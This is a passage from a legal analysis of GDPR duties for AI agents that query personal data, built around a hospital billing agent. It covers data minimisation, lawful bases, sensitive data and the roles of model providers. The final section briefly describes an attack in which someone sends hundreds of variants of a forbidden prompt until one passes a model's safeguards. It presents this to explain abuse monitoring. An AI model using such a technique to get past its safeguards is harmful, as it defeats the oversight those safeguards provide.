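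Aggregation does not always hide individuals. In one of the Board's examples, a public transport company wants statistics on journeys and finds that a single route could identify a passenger who lives in a sparsely populated area. It therefore cuts off the beginning and end of such routes. A count of one can also identify a patient in a hospital's statistics. If only one patient's invoice has the code for an uncovered experimental treatment, a clerk who knows who received that treatment learns that the patient's claim failed. The hospital could group rare codes under "other".

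The manager might then ask which invoices the hospital can resend with a new policy number. Twelve totals would be inadequate for this, because somebody has to correct particular invoices. If 250 of the rejections were due to expired policies, the agent needs the invoice number, policy number and expiry date for each, or 750 values in total.

| Question | Data the question justifies | Values returned | Values if the query takes every column |
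|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the insurer reject Moreno's invoice? | Four columns of one row | 4 | 80 |
| Which March invoices failed because a policy had expired? | Three columns of 250 rows | 750 | 20,000 |
| What were the most common reasons for rejection in March? | A count for each of 12 codes | 12 | 96,000 |

These figures are useful for comparing queries but measure harm only crudely. Staab and colleagues call the number of data fields accessed a naive measure of privacy risk, partly because it ignores connections between fields. A date of birth and a postcode may each reveal little, but together they can identify a patient even when the query omits the name. Fields also differ in sensitivity, so disclosing one diagnosis can do more harm than disclosing 50 invoice numbers.

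Whether a query leaves out rows or columns also matters. Staab and colleagues distinguish removing whole records from reducing the information in each record, by leaving fields out or making them less exact, for example by replacing an age with an age range. Removing records lowers the risk across the population but leaves the remaining people as exposed as before. An agent that fetches only Moreno's row, but all 80 columns of it, protects the other 499,999 patients without reducing Moreno's exposure.

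### Asking for an answer instead of the data

The AEPD illustrates minimisation with an organisation that needs to know whether one of its employees is on the guest list for an event. The organisation could download the list and search it, but it would then process the data of every other guest. It could instead ask the organiser whether the employee is on the list, or might even use a zero-knowledge method, a cryptographic technique that proves a statement without revealing the data behind it. The AEPD deliberately leaves open whether a person or an agent does the checking. In both cases, minimisation depends on how the organisation designed the task and what instructions it gave.

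The same approach could reduce the data fetched for the query about Moreno's invoice. Once the agent suspects that the policy has expired, it could check in the database whether the policy was valid on the invoice date, and receive a yes or no instead of a policy number and an expiry date. Article 25(1) allows the hospital to consider cost, so it need not build such a function for every question a clerk might ask. But cost is a weak reason not to build one for a check that the agent makes hundreds of times a month.

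The AEPD also applies minimisation both to the processing as a whole and to each operation within it. Its example is a system that answers emails automatically. The processing as a whole requires the recipient's name and an analysis of the reply's content, but no single operation requires both. The system does not need the name to check the reply's syntax, and when it sends the reply, it needs the name but has no reason to analyse the content.

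This second level matters for agents because they work in steps. Investigating and correcting rejected claims may require 12 columns overall, and a hospital that considered only the processing as a whole might give the model all 12 throughout. But looking up what a rejection code means requires only the code and the insurer's name, not the fact that the code came from Moreno's invoice. A letter to Moreno about her new policy requires her name and address, but not the insurer's internal code. This separation is hard to maintain when the software adds all results to one context window, because data fetched for an early step remain there during every later one. The hospital would have to remove the data between steps or give each step its own context.

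### Narrow access or wide context

The ICO tells organisations not to give agents access to information just because it "might be useful in the future", and to have a justifiable reason for both the access and the use. The ICO compares this with least privilege, the security principle that each user or program should have only the permissions its work requires. The AEPD recommends applying the "need to know" principle to agents, and warns against letting them get results by applying "brute force" to the volume of data.

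The people and organisations the ICO consulted disagreed about how to manage agents' access to information. Many wanted detailed controls, with an organisation or user choosing in advance what an agent may access for a specific purpose. Some suggested widening access gradually, once the system was shown to work correctly. Others preferred to give agents more varied information from the start, though they accepted that controls were important. They argued that context helps an agent learn, perform better and give more personalised results. Some also warned that agents without enough data and tools would be of very limited use.

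The argument for wide context is strongest when the user is also the person the data describes. Someone who opens their whole calendar to a personal assistant bears the risk and gets the better results. At the hospital, the clerk gets the convenience but the patients bear most of the risk, and personalising an answer about an insurance policy improves it little.

Better performance can still be a reason for wider access, because Article 5 requires data to be adequate as well as limited. The hospital could test whether wider access helps by putting several hundred past billing questions to the agent twice, once with access to 12 columns and once with 80, and comparing the answers. If the answers are equally good, the other 68 columns are unnecessary. If wider access helps with only one kind of question, the hospital can provide the relevant columns for that kind alone. The hospital could also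 show the results to a regulator, and the European Data Protection Board suggests measurable indicators as one way to demonstrate that a safeguard works.

### Whether unused access is itself a breach

Suppose the billing agent can read all 40 million values but, for a year, fetches only what each question requires. The hospital could argue that it has complied with Article 5(1)(c), which limits the data an organisation processes for a purpose, because it stores the doctors' notes lawfully for treatment and the agent has never read them for billing. A regulator could reply that Article 4 lists "making available" as an example of processing, so the hospital processed the notes for billing when it connected them to the agent. The hospital's argument is plausible under Article 5 alone.

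It is much weaker under Article 25(2), which expressly covers accessibility and does not mention whether anyone has used the access. In one of the European Data Protection Board's examples, a hospital by default lets only the medical staff assigned to a patient's treatment open the patient's file. The group grows if other departments become involved, and shrinks to a few employees in each department after the patient has gone home and the hospital has completed the billing. If a billing agent's access likewise depended on each patient's current situation, and 20,000 patients had unsettled bills, the agent could read 12 columns for those patients, or 240,000 values instead of 40 million.

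Regulators have fined organisations for giving human staff too much access to data. In 2018, Portugal's authority fined the Barreiro hospital, which had many more active doctor accounts than doctors, partly for breaching data minimisation. In December 2020, Sweden's authority fined several health care providers that had given staff access to patient records without properly analysing their needs and the risks. Neither authority had to show that an employee had misused a record. By contrast, the Dutch authority fined the Haga hospital in 2019 after dozens of employees had snooped in a well-known patient's file, and it based the fine on inadequate security.

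The most recent case concerns France Travail, the French public employment service. According to the CNIL's *Data breach* (2026), hackers tricked their way into the accounts of advisers at Cap Emploi, a network of organisations that helps people with disabilities find and keep work. Through these accounts they reached data, including national insurance numbers and addresses, on everyone registered with France Travail at the time or in the previous 20 years. They did not obtain complete files, which may contain health data. On 22 January 2026 the CNIL fined France Travail €5 million, half the maximum for this type of violation, and ordered it to prove that it was correcting the faults or pay €5,000 for each day of delay.

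One of the three faults was that advisers could open the files of people they were not supporting, so the hackers could reach more data. The others were weak login procedures and inadequate logging. France Travail had identified most of the appropriate measures in its own impact assessments but had not implemented them. France Travail (2026) responded that it took note of the decision and was fully aware of how serious the incident was.

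The decision shows that unused access can be costly, but not that it always violates data minimisation. The European Data Protection Board's *Data breach* summary gives Article 32, on security, as the legal basis. The CNIL also acted after an attack and did not fine the excessive permissions separately. Even so, the decision, together with the Portuguese and Swedish ones, leaves a hospital in a poor position if it cannot justify its agent's access to the notes. Unjustified standing access probably breaches Article 25(2) even if nothing goes wrong, and a leak would add a strong case under Article 32.

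Decisions about employees are an imperfect guide to agents. The authorities were concerned with how many people could open a file, whereas an agent is a single account. But every clerk who can question the billing agent may indirectly reach whatever that account can read, including notes that the hospital's ordinary software would hide from them. The risk of dismissal also deters most employees from opening files out of curiosity. An agent has no such curiosity, but it can't be deterred by dismissal, and a single careless query can retrieve more files than a snooping employee could read in a year.

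The reasons for granting wide access also differ. A doctor may have to treat an emergency patient not assigned to them, and the Board accepts that data must be available to those who need them in critical situations. Emergencies are rare in a billing office. The hospital can also change an agent's permissions from one task to the next, which would be impractical for hundreds of employees. The hospital therefore has less justification for giving the agent wide access than for giving it to staff.

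### When relevance is known only after looking

The examples so far assume that someone can tell in advance which columns a question requires, but often nobody can. Suppose an insurer rejects a claim for another patient's scan with a code that means only "claim incomplete". The missing item could be the referral, the treatment code, the date of the scan or the doctor's reasons for ordering it. An experienced clerk would look through the file. A defender of wide access could say that the agent should do the same, because it can identify the relevant column only after reading it.

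Article 5 does not specify whether necessity depends on what an organisation knew before it read the data or on what it discovered afterwards. Judging by hindsight would make every unsuccessful search unlawful and excuse a reckless search that happened to find the answer. It is fairer to judge each query by the information the agent had when it ran the query. If a missing referral was a likely cause of the problem, checking for a referral was necessary, even if it turned out to be in order.

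On this view, uncertainty justifies a further query, but not running every query at once. The agent can retrieve data in stages, starting with data that are likely to settle the question and reveal little, and continuing only if the question remains open. Staab and colleagues mention a related machine-learning technique, active feature-value acquisition, in which a system selectively obtains further details about a case instead of collecting them all at the start.

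For the rejected claims, the first stage could fetch the same four billing values as for Moreno. The second could fetch three more: the treatment code, the date of the scan and whether a referral exists. Only the third would open the doctor's note. Suppose the agent checks all 1,200 of March's rejected invoices and finds the reason for 1,000 in the first stage and another 150 in the second. It would fetch 4,800 values in the first stage, 600 in the second and 50 notes in the third, for a total of 5,450 values. Reading every column from the start would fetch 96,000. More importantly, the agent would open the notes of 50 patients instead of 1,200.

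A note counts as one value here, although it may run to several pages and include details of a patient's marriage or drinking. The AEPD warns that free text often contains personal information irrelevant to the task, and suggests first extracting the data an agent needs. The third stage could therefore return only the passage where the doctor explains the scan.

Staged retrieval takes longer, and each additional step sends the accumulated text to the provider again. An agent may also stop at the first plausible explanation. If a policy has expired and the referral is missing too, an agent that stops after the first stage will report only the expired policy, and the insurer will reject the corrected claim again. The data it fetched would then have been inadequate. The hospital can reduce this risk by deciding which checks belong together. For example, checking whether a referral exists reveals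 so little that this check could move to the first stage.

If the model decides when a stage has failed, it may open the notes in any uncertain case, and the stages will do little to limit its access. The ICO mentions that developers can make an agent get a person's permission when it needs personal information. Requiring permission before each of the three stages would produce more than a thousand requests a month, which clerks would soon approve without reading. Requiring it only before the third would produce 50, and each request could include what the first two stages found and why the note might help.

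## Lawful basis, and queries that touch sensitive data

A query that serves a proper purpose and fetches only the data it needs is still unlawful if the hospital has no lawful basis for it. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the CJEU confirmed that the six lawful bases in Article 6(1) of the GDPR are exhaustive, so an organisation cannot rely on any other ground, such as convenience.

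A lawful basis applies to processing for a purpose, so the hospital doesn't have to choose a new one each time a clerk types a question. But under Article 6, processing is lawful only "to the extent that" a basis applies. If a query goes beyond what the basis covers, the excess is unlawful, even if all the agent's earlier queries were lawful.

### When an agent needs a new ground

According to the AEPD, whether an organisation needs a new lawful basis depends on whether the agent adds processing or only replaces the means of carrying it out. In its example, an agent takes over travel booking from an employee and uses the same services the employee consulted, so the processing is the same and the organisation needs no new basis. The agent may reduce the processing, because an employee who browses travel sites can be tracked with cookies. If the agent adds processing, the organisation must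 establish a lawful basis for the addition and, for special category data, an exception to the ban in Article 9. One common addition is security monitoring of the agent, which the AEPD accepts as a legitimate interest if it is necessary and proportionate.

The clerk used to open Ana Moreno's invoice and read the rejection code and the policy details. An agent that reads the same four values for the same reason changes only the means of processing. The fair comparison is with what the clerk did, not with what the clerk's login allowed. No clerk read the records of 300 patients called Moreno to explain one invoice, so an agent that does this adds processing for 299 people.

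It is harder to say whether using an **outside model** needs a separate lawful ground. Taken literally, sending rows to the provider adds an operation, because no outside company received data when the clerk read the invoice. But the AEPD uses "processing" for a whole activity, such as billing, that consists of many operations. On that reading, sending the rows to a provider that works only on the hospital's instructions can rest on the same ground as the billing, as long as that ground really requires it. The AEPD still expects the hospital to tell patients and staff about the new recipient and to update its records of processing. If the provider uses the rows for its own ends, such as training, that use needs a separate ground.

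**Memory** more clearly adds processing. The AEPD tells controllers to consider whether they may use past customers' data each time the agent runs. If the billing agent keeps Moreno's case as an example, it processes her data again whenever another patient's policy expires.

The agent's **inferences** add processing when they go beyond the task. The clerk would also infer that Moreno's policy had expired by the invoice date, so the agent adds no processing by inferring it. It does add processing if it concludes that a patient who has changed insurers three times is a bad payer, because that was never part of the job. The ICO warns that agents can infer and create personal information rapidly and at scale, and that this may amount to profiling. Once the agent writes such a conclusion into a record, the hospital holds a new item of personal data that needs its own legal ground.

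The AEPD's test also presupposes that the old processing was lawful. If the billing clerks had no legal ground for reading patients' religion, the hospital does not gain one by giving their work to an agent.

### Contract, legal obligation and public task

Article 6(1)(b) covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), which concerned Facebook's use of data from other websites and apps, the CJEU held that processing is necessary only if the company could not achieve the main subject matter of the contract without it. SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find* reports that the Court doubted that personalised content met this test. The Court applied the same strict test in the later Mousse ruling.

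A private hospital that treats Moreno under a contract has a good case for relying on that contract to read her rejection code, because it can hardly get paid without knowing why the insurer refused. It has a weaker case for sending the code to an outside model, because a clerk could read the code instead. The contract is a ground for processing data only about the people who are party to it, so if Moreno's insurance comes through her husband's policy, the hospital can't rely on her contract to process data about him.

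A legal obligation is a lawful basis only if EU or national law imposes it. If the law requires a hospital to keep invoices for the tax office or send certain data to insurers, an agent can use the data needed to do so. No law obliges a hospital to answer whatever its staff ask, so this basis suits fixed tasks better than open questions.

Public hospitals will often rely on their public task, partly because Article 6 bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks. The public task also needs a basis in law. A public and a private hospital could therefore run identical billing agents on different grounds. Apart from legitimate interests and consent, the only remaining basis is protecting someone's life, which rarely matters in a billing office.

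### Working through legitimate interests

If the hospital is private and relies on legitimate interests for the agent, including the transmission to the provider, it must meet three conditions. It must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the patients' interests and rights must not override it. The European Data Protection Board restated these conditions in a July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

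A legitimate interest must be lawful, real and precisely defined, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026). "Recovering payment for care already given" fits that description. "Working more efficiently with AI" is less precise and mostly describes a means.

To show necessity, the hospital has to compare the agent with less intrusive ways of getting the same result. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to investigate a rejected invoice by hand and two minutes with the agent. For March's 1,200 rejections, the agent would save 160 hours. That is a good argument for having an agent, but not for letting it read 80 columns, because four columns would save just as much time. If a model on the hospital's own machines answered just as well, the hospital would also have to explain why it sends the data to anyone else.

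The balancing test then weighs the hospital's interest against the effect on patients, taking into account what they can reasonably expect. Most patients would expect a hospital to find out why an insurer refused to pay, but fewer would expect a technology company to receive their details in the process. Safeguards can tip the balance in the hospital's favour, but Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) objects to counting measures that only stop data from showing. It criticises output filters on trained models because they leave the personal data in the model. The same objection applies to a query. A filter that hides a diagnosis from the clerk does nothing about the copy the provider has already received, whereas a connection without the diagnosis column keeps the diagnosis from both the clerk and the provider. Replacing Moreno's name with an invoice number before transmission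 would also reduce the intrusion, as would a contract requiring the provider to delete prompts promptly.

A narrow agent with these safeguards should pass, but one that requests every column fails the necessity test before any balancing takes place. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) stresses that a controller must document the balancing test and tailor it to the specific activity, so a general assessment of "AI tools" would not be enough.

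Under Article 21, a patient can object to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task. The hospital must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for legal claims. It therefore needs a way to block the agent from reading one patient's row, which is difficult if a single service account can read the whole table.

### Why the user's consent does not cover everyone else

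Consent under the GDPR must come from the person the data are about, so a clerk cannot give it for Moreno. Patients cannot consent for other people either. Suppose the hospital puts an agent in its patient portal, and Moreno agrees to let it read her record. The record may name her next of kin, mention her father's hereditary illness and identify the doctors who treated her. Moreno's consent covers only the data about her, so the hospital needs another ground for the rest. Workplace assistants that search mailboxes raise the same problem on a larger scale, because every message has a sender and many mention other people. The AEPD lists exposing third parties' data through emails and meeting minutes among the risks of a badly configured agent.

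The European Data Protection Board reached a similar conclusion about scraping. According to Sidley, the Board considers consent unworkable where a company collects data indirectly and at scale, because the company typically has no direct relationship with the people concerned. A hospital has that relationship with its patients and could ask them, but consent must be freely given. The ICO doubts that organisations deploying agents can easily obtain explicit consent unless people have a genuine choice, such as a version of the service that works without their sensitive data. To offer that choice in billing, the hospital would have to handle some patients' invoices by hand.

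Patients could also withdraw their consent at any time. The AEPD suggests letting people set and change their consent by category of data, type of processing and recipient, across all the sources an agent uses. Building these controls would be a lot of work for a hospital that could rely on another legal ground. The AEPD also warns against letting agents give consent automatically, as a billing agent might if an insurer's website asked it to accept new terms.

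### The second condition for sensitive data

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. An organisation needs an exception as well as a lawful basis under Article 6. Legitimate interests and the performance of an ordinary contract are not exceptions, so the hospital would still need one after passing the test above. The Digital Omnibus proposal would add an exception for AI, but it is not yet law.

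Moreno's invoice counts as health data, and the most suitable exception for it is Article 9(2)(h), which covers processing necessary for providing health care or managing health care services, on the basis of law or a contract with a health professional. Recital 52 of the GDPR mentions settling health insurance claims in this context. For this exception to apply, Article 9(3) requires that the data be handled by, or under the responsibility of, someone with a legal duty of secrecy, so a hospital that sends rows to an outside model should be able to show how that duty extends to the provider's staff. If the hospital disputes the insurer's refusal, it may also be able to rely on the exception for legal claims.

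Article 9(2)(h) permits only processing that is necessary for a purpose, so it does not cover every sensitive column. It allows the agent to read the insurer's rejection code but not Moreno's religion.

### Sensitive columns nobody asked for

When the agent runs `SELECT *` on the surname Moreno, it retrieves the religion of 300 patients. Under the CJEU's case law, the hospital would have a poor defence if it argued that the clerk neither wanted nor saw this information. According to Korff's (2024) note on sensitive data and AI, it makes no difference under this case law whether the controller was trying to obtain the sensitive information, or whether the information is correct.

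The Court also held in Meta that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban applies to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. The ruling concerned data that Facebook gathered from people's visits to other websites and apps, so the Court did not decide what happens when an organisation queries its own records.

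The reasoning fits some hospital data better than others. A database can return the policy number without the religion, so the ban would apply to the religion values but not necessarily to the policy numbers. This does little to help the hospital, because it also shows how easily the agent could have left the religion out. Free text is closer to the situation in Meta. A doctor's note that explains why a patient needed a scan may also mention the patient's faith or sex life, and the agent cannot retrieve the note without those remarks. The hospital would then need an exception that covers the whole note, or a tool that extracts the relevant passage before the model receives it.

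The effect is greater for most other organisations. A hospital already has an exception for much of what its billing agent reads. A furniture shop whose customer table has a "disability" column for delivery arrangements may have no exception that covers a question about a late payment. If its agent answers that question by running `SELECT *` on the table, the query also returns the disability column and so falls under Article 9.

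### Facts that a query lets someone infer

Data can fall under Article 9 without stating anything sensitive. In the Lithuanian case, heads of publicly funded bodies declared their interests under an anti-corruption law, and an authority published the declarations online. These could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation. The CJEU held that Article 9 covers data that are "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, which quotes that phrase, warned that the practical implications could be significant.

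The Court went further in *Lindenapotheke* (2024). A German pharmacist used an online platform to sell medicines that only pharmacies may sell but that need no prescription. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist was processing health data without the customers' consent. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought the orders were not health data if they supported only "hypothetical or imprecise conclusions" about the buyer's health (Fratini, 2024). A customer might, for example, be buying for a relative. The Court disagreed, holding that it was enough that the customer was probably the person who would take the medicine.

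For example, when a customer asks an online pharmacy's delivery agent where a parcel is, the agent needs only the tracking number and dispatch date to answer. If it also fetches the product name, it has retrieved health data about an identifiable person, even though the database has no column called "health".

Agents make the problem worse by combining results. A list of invoice dates or a list of department codes reveals little on its own, but together they could show that a patient visits the cancer ward every three weeks, which suggests chemotherapy. A clerk who looked up one invoice would be unlikely to notice the pattern, but an agent with both lists in its context window can find it in seconds.

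The rulings leave unclear where indirect inference ends. Surnames can suggest ethnic origin, so on the broadest reading almost every customer database would consist of special category data. The ICO takes a more manageable approach under UK law. It tells organisations to assess whether their agent could infer and use such data in pursuing its purpose. If it could, they must either have a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition and tell people about the possibility, or restrict the agent technically. An EU hospital should be more cautious, because the CJEU considers what someone could conclude from the data as well as what the system does with them. The sensible check is whether the values a query returns, together with those already in the context window, would support a sensitive conclusion about a particular person.

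### The draft guidelines on incidental sensitive data

Companies that scrape the web to train AI models also collect sensitive data they did not seek. In its July draft, the European Data Protection Board draws on *GC and Others*, a CJEU ruling that gave search engines some flexibility under Article 9. The Board considers that the ruling may be relevant to "incidental and residual" collection, but requires a case-by-case analysis. Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements* sets out four conditions, and the controller must be able to demonstrate that it meets them all.

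The guidelines expressly exclude an organisation's own data, but note that the GDPR still applies to that data. A hospital could at most argue by analogy, and the table shows the extent to which that argument would succeed.

| Condition for scraping | Religion column | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| The processing resembles a search engine's | No, the hospital recorded the data itself | No, the hospital's own staff wrote them |
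| Sensitive data are incidental, and nobody set out to collect them | Incidental to the query, but the hospital collected them on purpose | True of some remarks, but not of the health data |
| It is difficult or impossible to tell whether sensitive data are present | No, the column's name reveals it | Only for the details of a particular note |
| The controller takes measures to prevent their collection and spread | Easy, by blocking the column | Possible but imperfect, by extracting passages |

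Privacy World criticises the search-engine analogy even for scraping. The CJEU could be flexible with search engines because they can remove a result at one person's request, but a developer cannot do the same with a trained model. A live database is closer to a search engine in this respect, since the hospital can block a row or column immediately. But an organisation with that much control can usually prevent the problem beforehand, so it has little need for flexibility.

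The analogy is more plausible for a shop whose support agent searches old emails in which a few customers mentioned an illness. The shop did not seek that information and may not know which emails contain it. But it would still be extending draft guidelines in a way the Board has not endorsed. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and in mid-November only the first version was on the EDPB's consultation page. Reed Smith does not expect a final version before the end of the year.

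### When the answer feeds a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Much of what agents do falls outside it, including telling a clerk that Moreno's policy has expired. The AEPD looks for effects that significantly change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, that are prolonged or permanent, or that lead to exclusion or discrimination. A decision need not look like a formal ruling. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accepts that even an online platform's choice of which content to show someone may qualify if the consequences can be serious. If the billing agent refused patients a payment plan without a person's involvement, Article 22 would probably apply. The hospital would then need to show that the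 decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Because the agent works with health data, Article 22(4) narrows these options to explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. A hospital that wants to avoid these requirements must have an employee make the decision, with the time, information and authority to depart from the agent's suggestion.

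## Whether the model provider is a processor

The hospital's legal ground for reading Ana Moreno's invoice can cover sending it to an outside model provider only if the provider acts as a processor. If the provider uses the invoice for its own purposes, it is a controller for that use, and the hospital must justify disclosing patient data to a second controller.

Model providers usually call themselves processors in their business contracts. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020), however, a company's role depends on what it actually does with the data. A company that decides why and how to process personal data is a controller even if its contract says otherwise.

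### Who decides why and how

Only a controller may decide the purpose of the processing and what the EDPB calls the essential means: which data to process, whose data, for how long, and who has access to them. A processor may choose the non-essential means, such as the software, the hardware and the detailed security measures. A company can be a controller for one operation and a processor for another, so each operation needs its own assessment.

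The hospital remains the controller even if it has no influence over the provider's standard terms. In one of the EDPB's examples, a cloud company offers storage on non-negotiable terms, and the customer is still the controller because it chose the service for its own purposes. Weak bargaining power also does not excuse a customer that accepts unlawful terms.

The **model provider** fits the definition of a processor when it runs the model on the hospital's prompts and does nothing else with them. Handling personal data may be incidental to running a general tool like a language model, and the EDPB treats some companies that process data incidentally as controllers. For example, a taxi firm that receives a passenger's name from an employer is a controller, because its service is transport and it decides for itself which data to collect and how long to keep them. But a call centre that opens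 a client's customer database to answer that client's customers is a processor, and so is an IT support company that inevitably sees personal data while maintaining a client's systems. The model provider is closer to the call centre, since it receives whatever rows the hospital's software sends and works on the hospital's task.

Agents make it harder to classify the provider as a processor. The choice of which data to process is an essential means, but when an agent writes free-form SQL, the model the provider trained chooses the columns. Even so, it would go too far to conclude that the provider decides which of Moreno's data to process, because nobody there considers her record and the model can obtain only what the hospital's permissions allow. But if the hospital lets the model choose freely among 80 columns, it has barely made a decision that the law reserves for it. Narrow permissions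 or fixed tools would show that the hospital had made that decision.

A customer may get the model through a **cloud reseller**. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Amazon and Google host and manage Claude models on their own platforms, and Anthropic ordinarily has no access to the prompts and answers. Amazon or Google is then the processor, and Anthropic only supplies the software. As an exception, Anthropic may review prompts to its most capable models for safety. It undertakes to do this on the customer's behalf, so one query could involve two processors. A reseller that only sells licences and never receives a prompt has no role in relation to patient data.

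### Roles by the direction the data take

The **operator of a connected tool** can have any of these roles or none. The AEPD extends its comparison with an office assistant to these operators and sorts their possible roles by type of data flow. The table applies the AEPD's cases to the billing agent.

| What the agent does | Example at the hospital | Role of the outside organisation |
|---|---|---|
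| Fetches non-personal information from a service that cannot link the request to a user | Looks up the meaning of a rejection code | None |
| Sends non-personal text to a service that does not link it to a user | Has a blank form letter translated | None |
| Sends non-personal text to a service that links it to a user to save the context | Has the letter translated under the clerk's own profile | Processor |
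| Sends personal data to a service as part of the task | Sends Moreno's row to the model | Processor |
| Fetches personal data that another organisation holds | Consults a public register | Separate controller |
| Passes personal data to an organisation with its own purposes | Sends a corrected claim to the insurer | Separate controller |
| Runs entirely as another company's service | The hospital rents the whole billing agent | Processor |

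In the translation example, the letter contains nothing about a patient, but a saved history of the clerk's requests is still personal data.

Direction alone does not always determine the role. The English version of the AEPD's guidance describes an agent that collects an employee's billing details from a car rental agency that the employer has hired, and calls this a relationship between two controllers. That label is probably a translation error, because the guidance introduces the case as a contrast to public registers and later seems to treat the same agency as a processor. Either way, the hospital has to ask whether it engaged the other organisation to process data on its behalf.

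The AEPD expects controllers to design and document these flows, and to identify every third party and its role. The hospital can do this if it lists the services its agent may call. If the agent can pick any service on the internet during a task, the hospital cannot know who will receive patient data, let alone have a contract with them.

### What the contract has to contain

Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that provide sufficient guarantees of compliance. According to the EDPB, this is a continuing duty, so the hospital has to check the guarantees again at intervals. The two sides also need a written contract, and a regulator can fine either of them if there isn't one. The contract has to describe the processing, including its purpose and duration, the types of data and the categories of people. It must also oblige the processor to:

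- process the data only on the controller's documented instructions;
- keep the data secure and bind its staff to confidentiality;
- engage further processors only with the controller's written authorisation;
- help the controller answer people's requests, report breaches and assess risks;
- delete or return the data at the end, as the controller chooses;
- provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits.

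The EDPB wants contracts to do more than repeat the GDPR. It considers "personal data" an inadequate description of the data, and wants the contract to specify which types of special category data are involved, such as information regarding health records.

By that standard, Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) would not suit the hospital as it stands. It leaves the categories of data and people for the customer to determine, and its entry for special categories reads "None". Moreno's invoice is health data, so the hospital would need to have that entry changed before connecting the agent. Under the addendum, Anthropic reports security breaches within 48 hours of becoming aware of them, and customers can normally audit it once a year at their own expense. The EDPB lets the parties settle the cost of audits, provided the fees are not so disproportionate that they deter audits.

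The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions under a separate regulation that largely mirrors the GDPR. In March 2024 it found that the European Commission's licence agreement for Microsoft 365 did not sufficiently specify which types of personal data Microsoft was to collect, or for which explicit purposes. It also found fault with transfers of data outside the EU. It ordered the Commission to correct the infringements by 9 December 2024, and from that date to suspend data flows to Microsoft and its sub-processors in countries without an EU decision recognising their data protection as adequate.

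Both the Commission and Microsoft challenged the decision in court. The EDPS closed its enforcement proceedings in July 2025, after the Commission had specified the data and purposes, tied Microsoft to documented instructions and restricted the transfers. The EDPS imposed no fine, but settling what the contract should have specified from the start took 16 months and the threat of a suspension. The EDPS made its findings against the Commission, which was the customer, and a hospital that signs an addendum that misdescribes its data would be in a similar position.

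### The companies behind the provider

If the hospital rents its agent from a software vendor, the vendor might use a model provider, which might in turn use a cloud company's servers. The model provider and the cloud company are then both sub-processors. Their contracts must impose the same data protection obligations as the hospital's contract with the vendor, and the vendor is liable to the hospital if a sub-processor fails to meet them.

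The controller can authorise sub-processors one by one or give a general authorisation. With individual authorisation, the EDPB treats the controller's silence as a refusal. With general authorisation, the processor must actively tell the controller about each change and give it a chance to object, and updating a list on a website is not enough. Anthropic's addendum uses general authorisation. Anthropic promises reasonable notice of a new sub-processor, and a customer that does not object within 15 days counts as having agreed, so the hospital needs someone to read these notices.

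The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) adds that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every sub-processor readily available at all times, however low the risk. The first processor proposes sub-processors, but the controller makes the final decision and is responsible for it. The controller can start from the information its processor supplies, but must check more thoroughly when the processing is high-risk, as a hospital's might be. It does not have to routinely request every contract in the chain.

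The opinion also deals with government orders. Article 28 allows a processor to depart from its instructions if EU law or a member state's law requires it to. Anthropic's exception is broader, covering any applicable law to which the company is subject, which could include US law. The EDPB examined a similar exception for any "law or binding order of a governmental body". The board did not consider that clause unlawful in itself, but refused to treat it as an instruction from the controller and thought it unlikely to be sufficient for data sent outside the European Economic Area. For such transfers, Anthropic's addendum incorporates the European Commission's standard clauses where the law requires them, and gives them precedence. The standard clauses distinguish foreign laws that undermine EU protection from those that do not, so the hospital's protection on this point depends mainly on them.

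### When a provider sets its own purposes

Under Article 28(10), a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing infringes the GDPR and counts as a controller for that processing. The EDPB gives the example of a marketing company that receives a client's customer database to advertise the client's products. If the company also uses the database to develop its own business, it becomes a controller for that use, even though the contract calls it a processor. The same test applies to four common uses of prompts.

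**Training** a general model is the provider's own purpose, because it improves a product the provider sells to everyone and the hospital can collect Moreno's bill without it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit the company from training models on business customers' content, but a customer can switch on a "Development Partner Mode", which lets Anthropic use that customer's data for purposes that include training. If a hospital administrator did so, Anthropic would have the hospital's permission but would still be using the data for its own purposes. The hospital would be giving patient records to another controller, and would need both a compatible purpose and an exception for health data. The provider can act as a processor when it adapts a model solely for the hospital's own use.

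Security measures can fall within a processor's role, since Article 32 obliges the provider to protect the data it handles. For example, logs that reveal an intruder on the provider's servers help protect Moreno's invoice and everything else there. But the AEPD lists security, along with retraining, as a possible use unrelated to the controller's purposes. These positions are compatible because a provider can use prompts to secure its customers' data or to investigate threats unrelated to those customers.

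**Abuse monitoring** is the most difficult of the four. Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from its most capable models ("Covered Models") for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. By default no employee can read the retained text, but a small group of reviewers can open conversations that automated systems have flagged.

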